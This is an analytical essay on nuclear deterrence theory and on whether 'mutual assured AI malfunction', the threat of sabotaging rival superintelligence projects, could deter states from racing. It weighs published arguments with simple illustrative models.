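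Deterrence means persuading someone not to act because the losses or risks would outweigh the gains. *Beyond deterrence* traces the two main forms of deterrence to the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to hurt the attacker more than the attack is worth, while deterrence by denial means making the attack likely to fail. A shopkeeper can use punishment by prosecuting thieves, or denial by locking the goods in a cabinet.

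Defending against nuclear weapons looked hopeless. In the Second World War, an air defence that shot down 90% of the bombers in every raid would have been a great success. Against 100 bombers carrying one atomic bomb each, the same defence would still let ten bombs through.

Within a year of Hiroshima, the strategist Bernard Brodie set out the case for deterring attack by threatening retaliation. Robert Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors. In *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor had no reason to fear retaliation. Otherwise, even if the aggressor won, it would suffer more destruction than any defeated country in history. A good chance of retaliation, or the belief that there was one, would be enough to deter an attack. From then on, he wrote, the chief purpose of the armed forces must be to avert wars rather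 than win them.

By 1967 this was official policy. Robert McNamara (1967), then the American defence secretary, defined assured destruction in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after a surprise first strike. He used "first-strike capability" to mean the ability to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), both sides have an assured-destruction capability and neither has a first-strike capability. Donald Brennan, an analyst who opposed the idea, popularised the acronym.

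### Forces that survive a first strike

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that a nuclear power deters attack only if it could strike back after being hit first. He thought it was a dangerous mistake to assume, as Brodie's argument might suggest, that any two nuclear powers deter each other automatically. He quotes a journalist who believed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even in strong shelters at ten separate bases, such a bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving an attack by those missiles.

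He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. The chances multiply, so a weapon with an 80% chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles would complete its mission only about a third of the time.

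Large numbers can compensate for poor odds. Suppose each of 100 warheads has a 5% chance of surviving an attack, and the fate of one has no bearing on the fate of the others. The chance that the attack destroys all of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.6%. The chance that at least one survives is therefore

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

If each of 100 warheads has a 5% chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others, five survive on average, and the chance that at least one survives is 99.4%. This calculation fails if the warheads share a weakness. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the attacker can block the launch orders on which all 100 depend. The chance of having at least one usable warhead falls to 0.9 × 99.4%, or about 89%, and building more warheads could not raise it above 90%. If a single flaw determined whether all 100 survived or none did, the chance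 that any survived would be 5%, the same as for one warhead.

Brodie pointed out in 1946 that the United States kept its president, the president's successors and its top commanders in one city, so a single bomb might leave nobody able to organise a response.

The United States responded by using several kinds of weapon with different weaknesses. McNamara listed 1,000 missiles in underground silos, 656 on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. A Soviet breakthrough in finding submarines would not have helped to destroy the silos. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and McNamara estimated that if 400 of them, or about 18%, got through, they would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

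Forces that can survive an attack also reduce the temptation to shoot first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how two rational opponents can reason their way into a war that neither wants. He gave the example of a homeowner with a gun who meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, and knows that the other has the same fear. Neither would have a reason to rush if shooting first would not save him.

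### Why both sides gave up most of their defences

In June 1967, McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused, which is understandable because interceptors are defensive weapons.

The danger comes from combining a defence with a first strike. Suppose a country has 100 interceptors, each with a 20% chance of hitting its target. If an enemy launches 100 warheads, about 80 get through. But if the country strikes first and leaves the enemy only five warheads, it can fire 20 interceptors at each. The chance that at least one gets through is then about 6%. A defence that is nearly useless against a full attack could therefore make a first strike look survivable, and the other side would have to worry about that.

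In the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), McNamara warned that a heavy American anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system would drive the Soviets to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out. In the same speech, he nevertheless announced a light system, mainly to defend against China.

Under the 1972 *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each country could defend only its capital and one missile field, with at most 100 interceptors at each. The treaty banned defences based at sea, in the air or in space. Each side would check compliance by its own means, such as satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide from it. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site each, according to NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers.

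The logic of MAD was only one reason for the treaty. The U.S. State Department records that McNamara also doubted that the missile defense system would work or justify its cost, and that officials widely agreed it could not fully defend the country, which would have made it easier to give up. The treaty also did less to curb offensive weapons than its signatories hoped in the preamble, because both sides kept adding warheads, largely by fitting several to each missile. The United States withdrew in 2002, citing the threat of missiles from smaller states.

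### Known attackers and leaders who want to live

A threat of retaliation works only if the victim knows whom to punish. Brodie thought the idea of an unidentified nuclear attacker "almost too preposterous to be worth answering", because a war would follow obvious hostility and there were only two or three great powers. He worried more that governments might agree to ban nuclear weapons and one of them might secretly keep some. He thought this would be among the most disastrous situations imaginable, because that government could attack without fear of retaliation.

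Deterrence by punishment also depends on leaders not wanting their countries destroyed. Brodie could not rule out irresponsible or desperate rulers, but he hoped that at least their generals would see that they could no longer attack without heavy losses.

A leader who values survival creates a different problem, because carrying out a threat to retaliate may be irrational. Retaliation would not bring back destroyed cities, and it might provoke further attacks. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four ways to make such a threat plausible. The threatener can make an irrevocable commitment, stake something it would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational.

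The threat was hardest to believe when the United States made it on behalf of an ally. French leaders doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York for Paris, and France built its own bomb.

### The prisoner's dilemma and Chicken

Two simple games describe different parts of the rivalry. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by taking advantage of the other, whatever the other does. The table applies this game to building weapons, with outcomes ranked from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) and the American result listed first.

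| | Soviet Union limits its weapons | Soviet Union builds more |
|---|---|---|
| United States limits its weapons | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States builds more | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the Soviet Union holds back, the United States gets 4 by building weapons and 3 by holding back. If the Soviet Union builds, the United States gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Building is better in both cases, and the Soviet Union faces the same choice, so both build and each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back.

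Two players who expect to meet again can escape this trap if each cooperates for as long as the other does. Kluth attributes the stability of the Cold War to this repetition. But repetition helps only if each side can see when the other cheats, which is why the 1972 treaty protected the satellites that each side used to monitor the other.

A crisis is more like Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other. Neither driver has a choice that is always best, because each wants to stand firm only if the other will yield. The numbers here are gains and losses, and war is 100 times as bad as losing the dispute.

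| | Soviet Union backs down | Soviet Union stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| United States backs down | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| United States stands firm | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

With these payoffs, standing firm is worthwhile only if the other side has less than a 1% chance of doing the same. Each government therefore tries to convince its rival that it will not yield, and both may succeed.

Suppose each side would lose 1 by yielding in a dispute and 100 in a war. A threat to start the war deliberately would be hard to believe. Schelling's solution was a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government takes a step that might lead to war by accident or miscalculation, even though neither side would choose war. A 2% risk of war is an expected loss of 2, twice the loss from yielding, so it may be enough to make the other side yield. The government making the threat runs the same risk.

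A roundtable published by RJISSF, an academic forum on international security, observes that this strategy assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war. The threat is credible only if leaders can lose control of events, and in that case any crisis in which they use it could end in a war that nobody intended.

### Smaller wars

MAD may also make smaller wars more likely. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, one may feel safe starting a limited war. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox, which Snyder described in 1965. Brodie had earlier warned that the bomb might deter direct attacks on great powers without preventing the crises that usually lead to war (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2012).

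India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The next year, Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir and fought a war with India near the town of Kargil. Pakistan's leaders probably expected their nuclear weapons to limit India's response. India did not send its own troops across the line, so nuclear weapons may have both encouraged the war and kept it small.

The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* stated that American forces must deter a surprise attack and also prevent the Soviet Union from escalating a local war into a general nuclear war. The more convincingly they prevented escalation, the safer a local war would have seemed.

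### Near misses

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, which could have led to war without either leader choosing it. On October 27, a Soviet officer in Cuba had an American spy plane shot down without Moscow's permission, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Witnesses disagree about how close the crew of a Soviet submarine came to firing a nuclear torpedo that same day. American planners did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

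Nikita Khrushchev removed the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) modelled the crisis mathematically as brinkmanship, and their results also suggest that the two countries came very close to war. Such models depend on assumptions about what each leader would have risked, so they cannot establish how close war was.

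Other close calls began with faulty equipment or human error. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, complained that novelists had described more explicitly than analysts how an accidental war might start. These incidents have since become public:

- In January 1961, an American B-52 broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.
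- In November 1979, a training exercise appeared on live American warning screens as a large Soviet attack. Officers checked other sensors, which showed nothing.
- In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more and reported a false alarm. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches.
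- In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and an aide brought President Yeltsin the equipment for ordering a launch.

None of these incidents necessarily came close to causing a war. Petrov's superiors, for example, could have waited to see whether radar confirmed an attack. But the false alarm came at a time of high tension, and if Petrov had been less sceptical in his report, they would have had only minutes to decide.

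The 1961 accident illustrates a conflict between preventing accidents and ensuring that weapons survive an attack. The B-52 was on airborne alert, which protects bombers from a surprise attack on their bases. Wohlstetter had warned that more armed flights would mean more accidents. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* suggested coded locks as a partial remedy, but a lock cannot help if the person with the codes believes a false alarm.

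### Did MAD keep the peace?

Defenders of MAD point out that the great powers fought two world wars in the 31 years before Hiroshima and have fought none in the 81 years since. In 1967 the American scientist Paul Doty called mutual deterrence an unpleasant code to live by, but one that had worked. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz later argued that nuclear weapons make even reckless leaders careful, because the consequences of a mistake are so clear. The Cuban crisis gives his argument some support, since both leaders became more cautious as the danger grew.

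The quiet years are weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose the risk of nuclear war had been 1% every year. The chance of getting through 80 years without one would still be

0.99^80 ≈ 45%

If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of eighty years without one would be about 45%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 92%. Eighty years without nuclear war are only about twice as likely under the lower risk, which is not enough to tell the two apart. By the rule of three, though, the record makes a constant risk above about 4% a year hard to believe.

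*The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a university course page, dates mutual deterrence only from 1968, after periods of American monopoly, a "delicate balance" and American superiority. If that is right, MAD in the strict sense cannot explain the first two decades of peace, including the outcome in Cuba. Brodie's looser version can explain them, because the Soviet Union could probably have destroyed at least a few American cities in 1962.

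The political scientist John Mueller argued that memories of the Second World War would have kept the great powers from fighting even without nuclear weapons. The superpowers also had no border dispute and were fairly content with what they held. But the memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second, so Mueller's explanation is probably incomplete.

Nina Tannenwald has argued that a "nuclear taboo", a widespread moral revulsion against using these weapons, also restrained leaders. The taboo helps explain why the United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, which MAD explains poorly because North Vietnam could not have retaliated in kind. Fear of Soviet and Chinese reactions also restrained American officials. The taboo may be weaker among the public. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, nearly 60% of Americans surveyed approved of a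 hypothetical nuclear strike on an Iranian city to avoid a costly invasion.

Fear of retaliation probably made either superpower less likely to attack the other deliberately, but this does not show that the arrangement was safe. Suppose that without nuclear weapons, the great powers would fight a war that killed 70 million people every 50 years, an average of 1.4 million deaths a year. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, a 1% yearly risk means an average of 10 million deaths a year, and a 0.1% risk means 1 million. On these assumptions, MAD is far worse than having no nuclear weapons at the higher risk and slightly better at the lower, and 80 years without a nuclear war is too short a period to tell which risk is right.

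### What an imitation for AI would need

Some strategists hope that a similar threat could restrain rivals in advanced AI, as in mutual assured AI malfunction, where the punishment would be sabotage. MAD suggests that such an arrangement would have to meet these conditions:

- A country can still carry out its threat after its rival has made the first move, including anything the rival could do with a newly built superintelligence.
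- The means of carrying it out do not share a weakness. Ten cyberattacks that rely on the same software flaw would all fail once the rival fixed it.
- Neither side can protect itself well enough to ignore the threat.
- Governments can recognise the forbidden act and tell who committed it. A missile attack is hard to mistake for ordinary business, but a training run may look like one.
- Leaders fear the punishment more than they fear losing the race, and believe that their rival would accept the cost of inflicting it.
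- Officials have time to check a warning before they respond, and a mistaken response would not start a larger war.
- If the threat ultimately depends on nuclear retaliation, the weapons must remain able to survive an attack, although Modern War Institute warns that advanced AI might make submarines easier to find.

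## Would the threat of sabotage deter a state from racing to superintelligence?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the best-known attempt to design an AI counterpart to MAD. Dan Hendrycks directs the research group Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt used to head Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper argues that each great power's ability to sabotage the other's project could keep both from racing.

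### The argument, premise by premise

A rival's superintelligence project threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails. The rival might use the system to dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of the system, which could endanger every country, including the rival's allies.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, identifies fully automated AI research as the greatest danger. A lead of a few months means little while humans do the research, but if AI systems designed their successors at machine speed, a small lead might become overwhelming in the same few months.

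The next premise is that such projects are easy to damage. They need hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in data centres that are hard to put underground, and their supply chains are fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja also call security at most AI companies remarkably lax. Protecting a project properly would take time and money that a racing state would rather spend on research.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will disable a rival's project when they see it as an imminent threat. They describe an escalation ladder that starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally broader hostilities, which could threaten assets unrelated to AI.

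The last step in the argument is that a government that expects sabotage will hold back. This step makes the argument a theory of deterrence rather than just a prediction of sabotage. It could fail even if the earlier steps hold, because a government might expect sabotage and race anyway, just as smugglers carry on even though they expect to lose some shipments.

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as the position the leading AI powers are already in, and says it is not advocating attacks. It recommends that governments make the arrangement more stable by telling one another what they would regard as intolerable, making the escalation ladder clear, accepting inspections, and not protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals take it as preparation for a dash to superintelligence.

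Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that it is unclear whether the MAIM paper predicts a MAIM world or recommends one. In an unsigned comment below their article, a defender of MAIM concedes that the paper could have been clearer. The two claims need different evidence, because the prediction fails if governments would not dare to attack, while the recommendation fails if the world would be safer without the threat.

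### How MAIM differs from MAD

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| When the response comes | After a nuclear attack, as retaliation | Before a rival's project succeeds, as prevention |
| How it deters | By punishment | Mainly by denial, with punishment at the top of the ladder |
| What the response destroys | Cities, industry and much of the population | An AI project, and possibly other assets |
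| What has to stay vulnerable | Both countries' populations | Both countries' AI projects |
| What counts as success | No nuclear war | No destabilising bid for superintelligence, and no war over one, until states can set up a more verifiable arrangement |

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the parallel with MAD was only a teaching aid, and that MAIM is closer to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This comparison is better, but it is less reassuring about deterrence. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges, but Iran kept enriching uranium for years. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China have them.

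### When would the threat be enough?

A simple model separates the quantities in dispute. Suppose a state gains V if its project succeeds, and pays c to race whatever happens. With probability m, a rival disables the project. The state then loses the prize and suffers a further loss L, such as damage to the rest of its economy. Its expected payoff from racing is

(1 − m)V − c − mL

If holding back is worth zero, the threat deters the state when that payoff is negative, so when

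(1 − m)V < c + mL

Rearranging gives the smallest probability of sabotage that would be enough:

m > (V − c) / (V + L)

The table shows this threshold for a racing cost of 5. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Value of the prize (V) | No further loss (L = 0) | L = 50 | L = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 63% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 95% | 83% |

A threat only to stop the project deters a state only if the sabotage is almost certain to work. Adding a punishment lowers the required likelihood of success a good deal, but a larger prize raises it again. This is MIRI's main doubt about incentives. If leaders believe that superintelligence would bring permanent security and that coming second would mean subjugation, few penalties are large enough to offset the prize.

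The probability m is the product of three probabilities. Suppose the racing state thinks there is a 90% chance that its rival will notice the project in time, an 80% chance that the rival will then dare to act, and a 90% chance that the attack will work. Multiplying these gives about 65%, which is just above the 63% threshold and far below 95%.

Governments may be more cautious than the model assumes. MIRI points out that states are often risk-averse, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might stop them even when the average payoff is positive. It also warns that fear or ambition could push leaders to race despite the risk.

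A state also has more than one decision-maker. American AI companies would get much of the benefit of winning the race, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a war. A threat that frightens the government therefore slows the race only if the government restrains the companies.

### Is losing a programme worse than giving it up?

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object that a MAIM threat might not deter at all. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state loses essentially as much by halting its AI development as by suffering an attack, because either way it loses the programme. It might therefore as well keep racing and hope to avoid that loss.

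In the model, their objection amounts to setting L at zero. They are right that the threat is then weak, since with a prize of 100 and a cost of 5, even a 6% chance of success makes racing worthwhile. A state that has already paid for its data centres is harder to deter. If only 1 of the original cost of 5 remains to be spent, the chance of successful sabotage needed to deter the state rises from 95% to 99%.

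But the two losses are equal only if the rival demands an end to all advanced AI work. Hendrycks and colleagues single out fully automated AI research. A state that gave up only this research would keep its ordinary AI industry, whereas an attack could also disable data centres that serve banks and hospitals. L would then be above zero, which would weaken the objection.

The threat of sabotage is more likely to deter a state if the state has to give up only a narrow range of AI work. MIRI doubts that anyone can make a demand that narrow, because a model built to be better at programming will usually be better at AI research too. The more work a state must give up, the closer its losses from obeying come to its losses from an attack.

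Hendrycks and Khoja do not argue that the two losses differ. They reply that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to deter a determined state, which concedes the point for that state. They also say that no state would in practice pursue dominance at all costs if it expected a strong response, but this assumes the answer to the question the RAND researchers raised.

In MIRI's more damaging version of the objection, sabotage usually delays a project without ending it. The developer can return to an earlier saved version of the model, repair the equipment or move the work elsewhere. Suppose a disabled project is still worth half the original prize because the state finishes it later. With L at zero, a state that is certain to suffer sabotage still gains 50 − 5 = 45, so no probability of sabotage will deter it. With L at 50, the probability needed to deter it rises from 63% to 95%.

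Delay matters more if the rival wins in the meantime, because coming second is worth little. But under MAIM the rival's project is supposed to be just as vulnerable. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued more slowly. He had not yet seen an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and players also risk much less than real leaders.

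If sabotage only delays a rival's AI project, the threat has to rely on punishment. Punishment lowers the threshold in the model, but it means threatening targets other than the project. MIRI considers this far more dangerous because each side's response is then more likely to lead to a wider war.

### Does MAIM need retaliation or attribution?

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with seven conditions that they think made MAD work, and find that it meets none of them in the same way. They doubt that a state could count on striking back after an attack by advanced AI, or that its counterattack would succeed. They also point out that an AI-run cyberattack could imitate another country's methods, so the victim might not know whom to punish.

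Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these conditions belong to a different kind of deterrence. Under MAIM, a state disables a project because the project threatens it, without waiting for an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, which is otherwise critical, also says that retaliatory strikes are not MAIM's core mechanism.

This reply answers the objection as Wildeford and Delaney put it, because a state can sabotage a superintelligence project even if it couldn't survive an attack by the resulting superintelligence. But the reply doesn't fit everything in the original paper, whose conclusion refers to a "retaliatory response" and whose escalation ladder ends with threats to non-AI assets. Without those threats, MAIM would rely on denial alone, so the 95% threshold would apply.

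The reply about attribution is also right, though incomplete. A state that expects somebody to wreck its project has a reason not to start, even if it would never learn who did it. Secrecy may even make the threat more believable, because a saboteur who expects to stay anonymous has less to fear.

However, Hendrycks and Khoja also write that where other communication has failed, a state can use a first escalation to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. A training run that fails for no apparent reason does not send that message, because the developer may blame a software fault. Even if it suspects sabotage, it needs to know whose demands to meet, and it might blame the wrong country. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of this debate, notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, since it cannot otherwise compete.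 If Russia acted and the United States punished China, the anonymity of the attack would have caused the war that deterrence was meant to prevent.

### Who deters the saboteur?

Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that a state considering sabotage against a nuclear power has to consider how that power might retaliate. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

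Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the saboteur would lose 100 if its rival succeeded, and that an attack would cut the rival's chance of success by 50 percentage points. The attack would then reduce the saboteur's expected loss by 50, so it will attack only if the expected loss from the rival's reaction is less than 50.

A racing state can defend itself by making sabotage harder and riskier. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden its data centres and make it difficult for rivals to know where to strike. They call this risky but are not sure it is riskier than MAIM without agreed rules.

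Hendrycks and Khoja answer that escalation can be gradual. A state might begin with measures that governments already use against one another, and escalate only if its rival persisted. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands would readily prepare such measures. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger, just as MAD came to be accepted though it would have sounded absurd in 1930.

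Threats of minor sabotage are credible but weak. A minor cyberattack carries little risk for the saboteur, so the racing state will believe the threat, but it will also expect to recover. An attack on a major data centre might set the project back much further, but the threat is harder to believe because a government considering such an attack would have to fear war. Gradual escalation cannot entirely remove this difficulty, though it can make a later threat more believable by showing that the saboteur is serious.

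The RAND researchers also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe the bid for total dominance, and that disrupting it is self-defence. Their reply is persuasive if a project would let one state overpower all others. But the state under attack would probably describe its data centres as ordinary business, and deterrence depends on how that state would react.

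### Does MAIM invite early strikes?

MIRI calls MAIM "highly unstable" because the stakes are immense, the thresholds are vague, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept being inferior. The RAND researchers worry that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early.

Early attacks can be rational even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival is moving its project into hardened sites, and an attack would cut its chance of success by 50 percentage points today but only 20 points in two years. If the loss from the rival's success is again 100, an attack today prevents an expected loss of 50, while an attack in two years prevents only 20. If the expected harm from a reaction is 30, only the earlier attack is worthwhile. The government has to attack before it knows whether the project is dangerous, or lose the chance to attack while doing so is still worthwhile.

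Under MAD, states had no reason to hurry because their forces could survive a first strike. Under MAIM, a government could safely wait because rival AI projects would remain open to attack. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues discourage hardening those projects. According to Delaney, the approach implies that anyone who favours MAIM should build data centres far from cities and important infrastructure, and should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity.

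That advice conflicts with other good reasons for security. A company that leaves its weights easy for a foreign government to reach may also leave them easy for criminals to reach, and the threat of sabotage cannot deter criminals. A rival may misread ordinary security improvements as preparation for a race.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence, because mutual threats would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. But it expects deterrence to be temporary. If projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

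Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for tensions that come from the race itself. They argue that a government that fears a rival's superintelligence will consider attacking it whether or not anyone has named a doctrine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) supports this premise by arguing that an AI race would aggravate existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI staff also treat mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default. They think such a world would probably be safer than an international arms race, though states could still build systems they cannot control.

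The reply is right to compare MAIM with its alternative, which may be a race in which governments attack without having discussed their limits. Showing that MAIM is dangerous is therefore not enough to reject it. But the reply does not show that MAIM's recommendations reduce the danger. Talks, inspections and clear warnings probably would reduce it. Keeping projects vulnerable might not, because it lets governments wait longer before attacking but also makes an attack more likely to succeed. Convincing governments that a rival's AI project may amount to an act of war could also create fears they did not yet have.

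### Is slowing a racer enough?

Hendrycks and Khoja's third reply is that MAIM needn't prevent superintelligence to be worthwhile. Even a state determined to race would have to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. If rivals threaten to sabotage projects that use the most dangerous methods in particular, the state may choose safer ones. If it rejects every request for openness, other governments at least learn what kind of state they are dealing with.

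This is a sound argument that MAIM is useful, and it fits the tabletop exercises in which both sides carried on at a slower pace, but it does not show that sabotage deters. The argument also depends on how developers use the extra time. A company under attack may become more careful, or it may hide its work, refuse outside evaluators and cut safety tests to recover the lost months. Sabotage that slows only one side gives its competitor a lead.

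Delaney roughly estimates the chance of such a slowdown, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months.

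By his own definitions, the first two steps are enough for a delay of that length, so the chance of a delay should be 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also gives way. Neither figure covers the outcome that MAIM's designers want most, in which the leading state holds back beforehand and no attack takes place. The percentages are one researcher's judgements, but they show that someone can think each step more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

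### What holding back is worth

The simple model sets the value of holding back at zero, but a state that holds back may see its rival win. Suppose that risk amounts to an expected loss of 50, and that the state would face the same loss if its own project were disabled. Success would then be worth 150 more than either of those outcomes, which has the same effect as a larger prize. With L at 50, the threshold rises from 63% to about 73%.

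Deterrence requires both a threat and a believable promise that a rival will be left in peace if it cooperates, a point *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) takes from Thomas Schelling. If the United States threatened Chinese projects while racing ahead with its own, China would gain nothing by obeying. The paper explores speculative ways to make restraint believable, including AI systems or weapons that would automatically degrade on credible evidence of a broken promise. It concedes that a country could train new systems without the mechanism, and that an enemy must not be able to fake the trigger.

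Formal models of the race also suggest that deterrence depends on who would bear the harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence, where the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hurt both equally. The shared harm lowers the payoffs from moving first and from waiting by the same amount, so it gives neither player a reason to wait. A large enough penalty that falls only on the player who deploys unsafely does restrain that player, as does an arrangement to share the prize.

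Tan does not model sabotage, but the further loss L resembles his private penalty because the racing state bears it alone. A rival might impose such a loss where no court could. Sharing the prize would also discourage racing, by reducing V, and a rival could force this by stealing the winner's model. The anonymous defender of MAIM counts theft of weights as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states.

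Tan also finds that verification slows the race during development but makes it less stable near the end, when a player may try to break away, and that sharing the prize can reduce this instability. This complicates Hendrycks and Khoja's hope that deterrence will mature into a system of inspections. Inspections may need to come with a credible offer to share the benefits of superintelligence, which threats of sabotage alone do not provide.

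Two of the original RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict through resilience, without disrupting American technological progress. Making AI projects able to withstand an attack would reduce the temptation to strike them, but it would also weaken the threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on, one of the few threats that might stop a state from racing. The choice between resilience and MAIM depends partly on whether a war over superintelligence is more likely than a loss of control by whoever builds it first.

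## Could rivals see a dangerous AI project and stop it in time?

To carry out the threat behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a government would have to notice a dangerous project, recognise that it had gone too far, and disable it before it succeeded.

### What can outsiders see?

In August 1964, American intelligence analysts concluded from satellite photographs that China had a nuclear test site at Lop Nor, in its western desert, that could be ready in about two months. They doubted that China had enough bomb material, so they expected no test before the end of the year. China tested its first bomb on October 16. The analysts had also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium.

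AI projects have a similar mix of visible and hidden parts. Epoch AI, which tracks data centres using satellite images and public records, ranked Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest in operation in September 2026. Its capacity was about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nobody can hide a site that size, but photographs of it don't show what the chips are computing.

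The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made this his main objection to MAIM in an August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers. He thinks the plan relies too much on compute, chips and data centres, when new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data might matter as much. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less than the leading American models and needed much less infrastructure. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

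DeepSeek had published a detailed paper on R1's underlying model a month before R1 came out, so officials missed the significance of work that was already public. R1 did not overtake the American models, though, so it is not an example of a rival secretly pulling ahead.

Arnold also points out that at least a dozen American companies are developing frontier models, some at several sites. He thinks monitoring is easier for China, because Western companies have lax security and an open society is easier to spy on. Chinese companies publish many of their models, but they have close ties to their government and are probably much harder to infiltrate. If he is right, China would probably notice an American project, while a Chinese project would have a better chance of going undetected, so the threat of sabotage would restrain the United States more than China.

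Spying on a rival's AI project also creates problems. An agent who can find out how far the project has got may be able to steal its methods too, and the rival cannot tell which the agent came to do. A government that fears sabotage has a reason to spread false information that understates its progress.

### How many alarms would be false?

In Arnold's example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. Analysts could also make the opposite mistake and miss a new kind of model until it was too late to respond.

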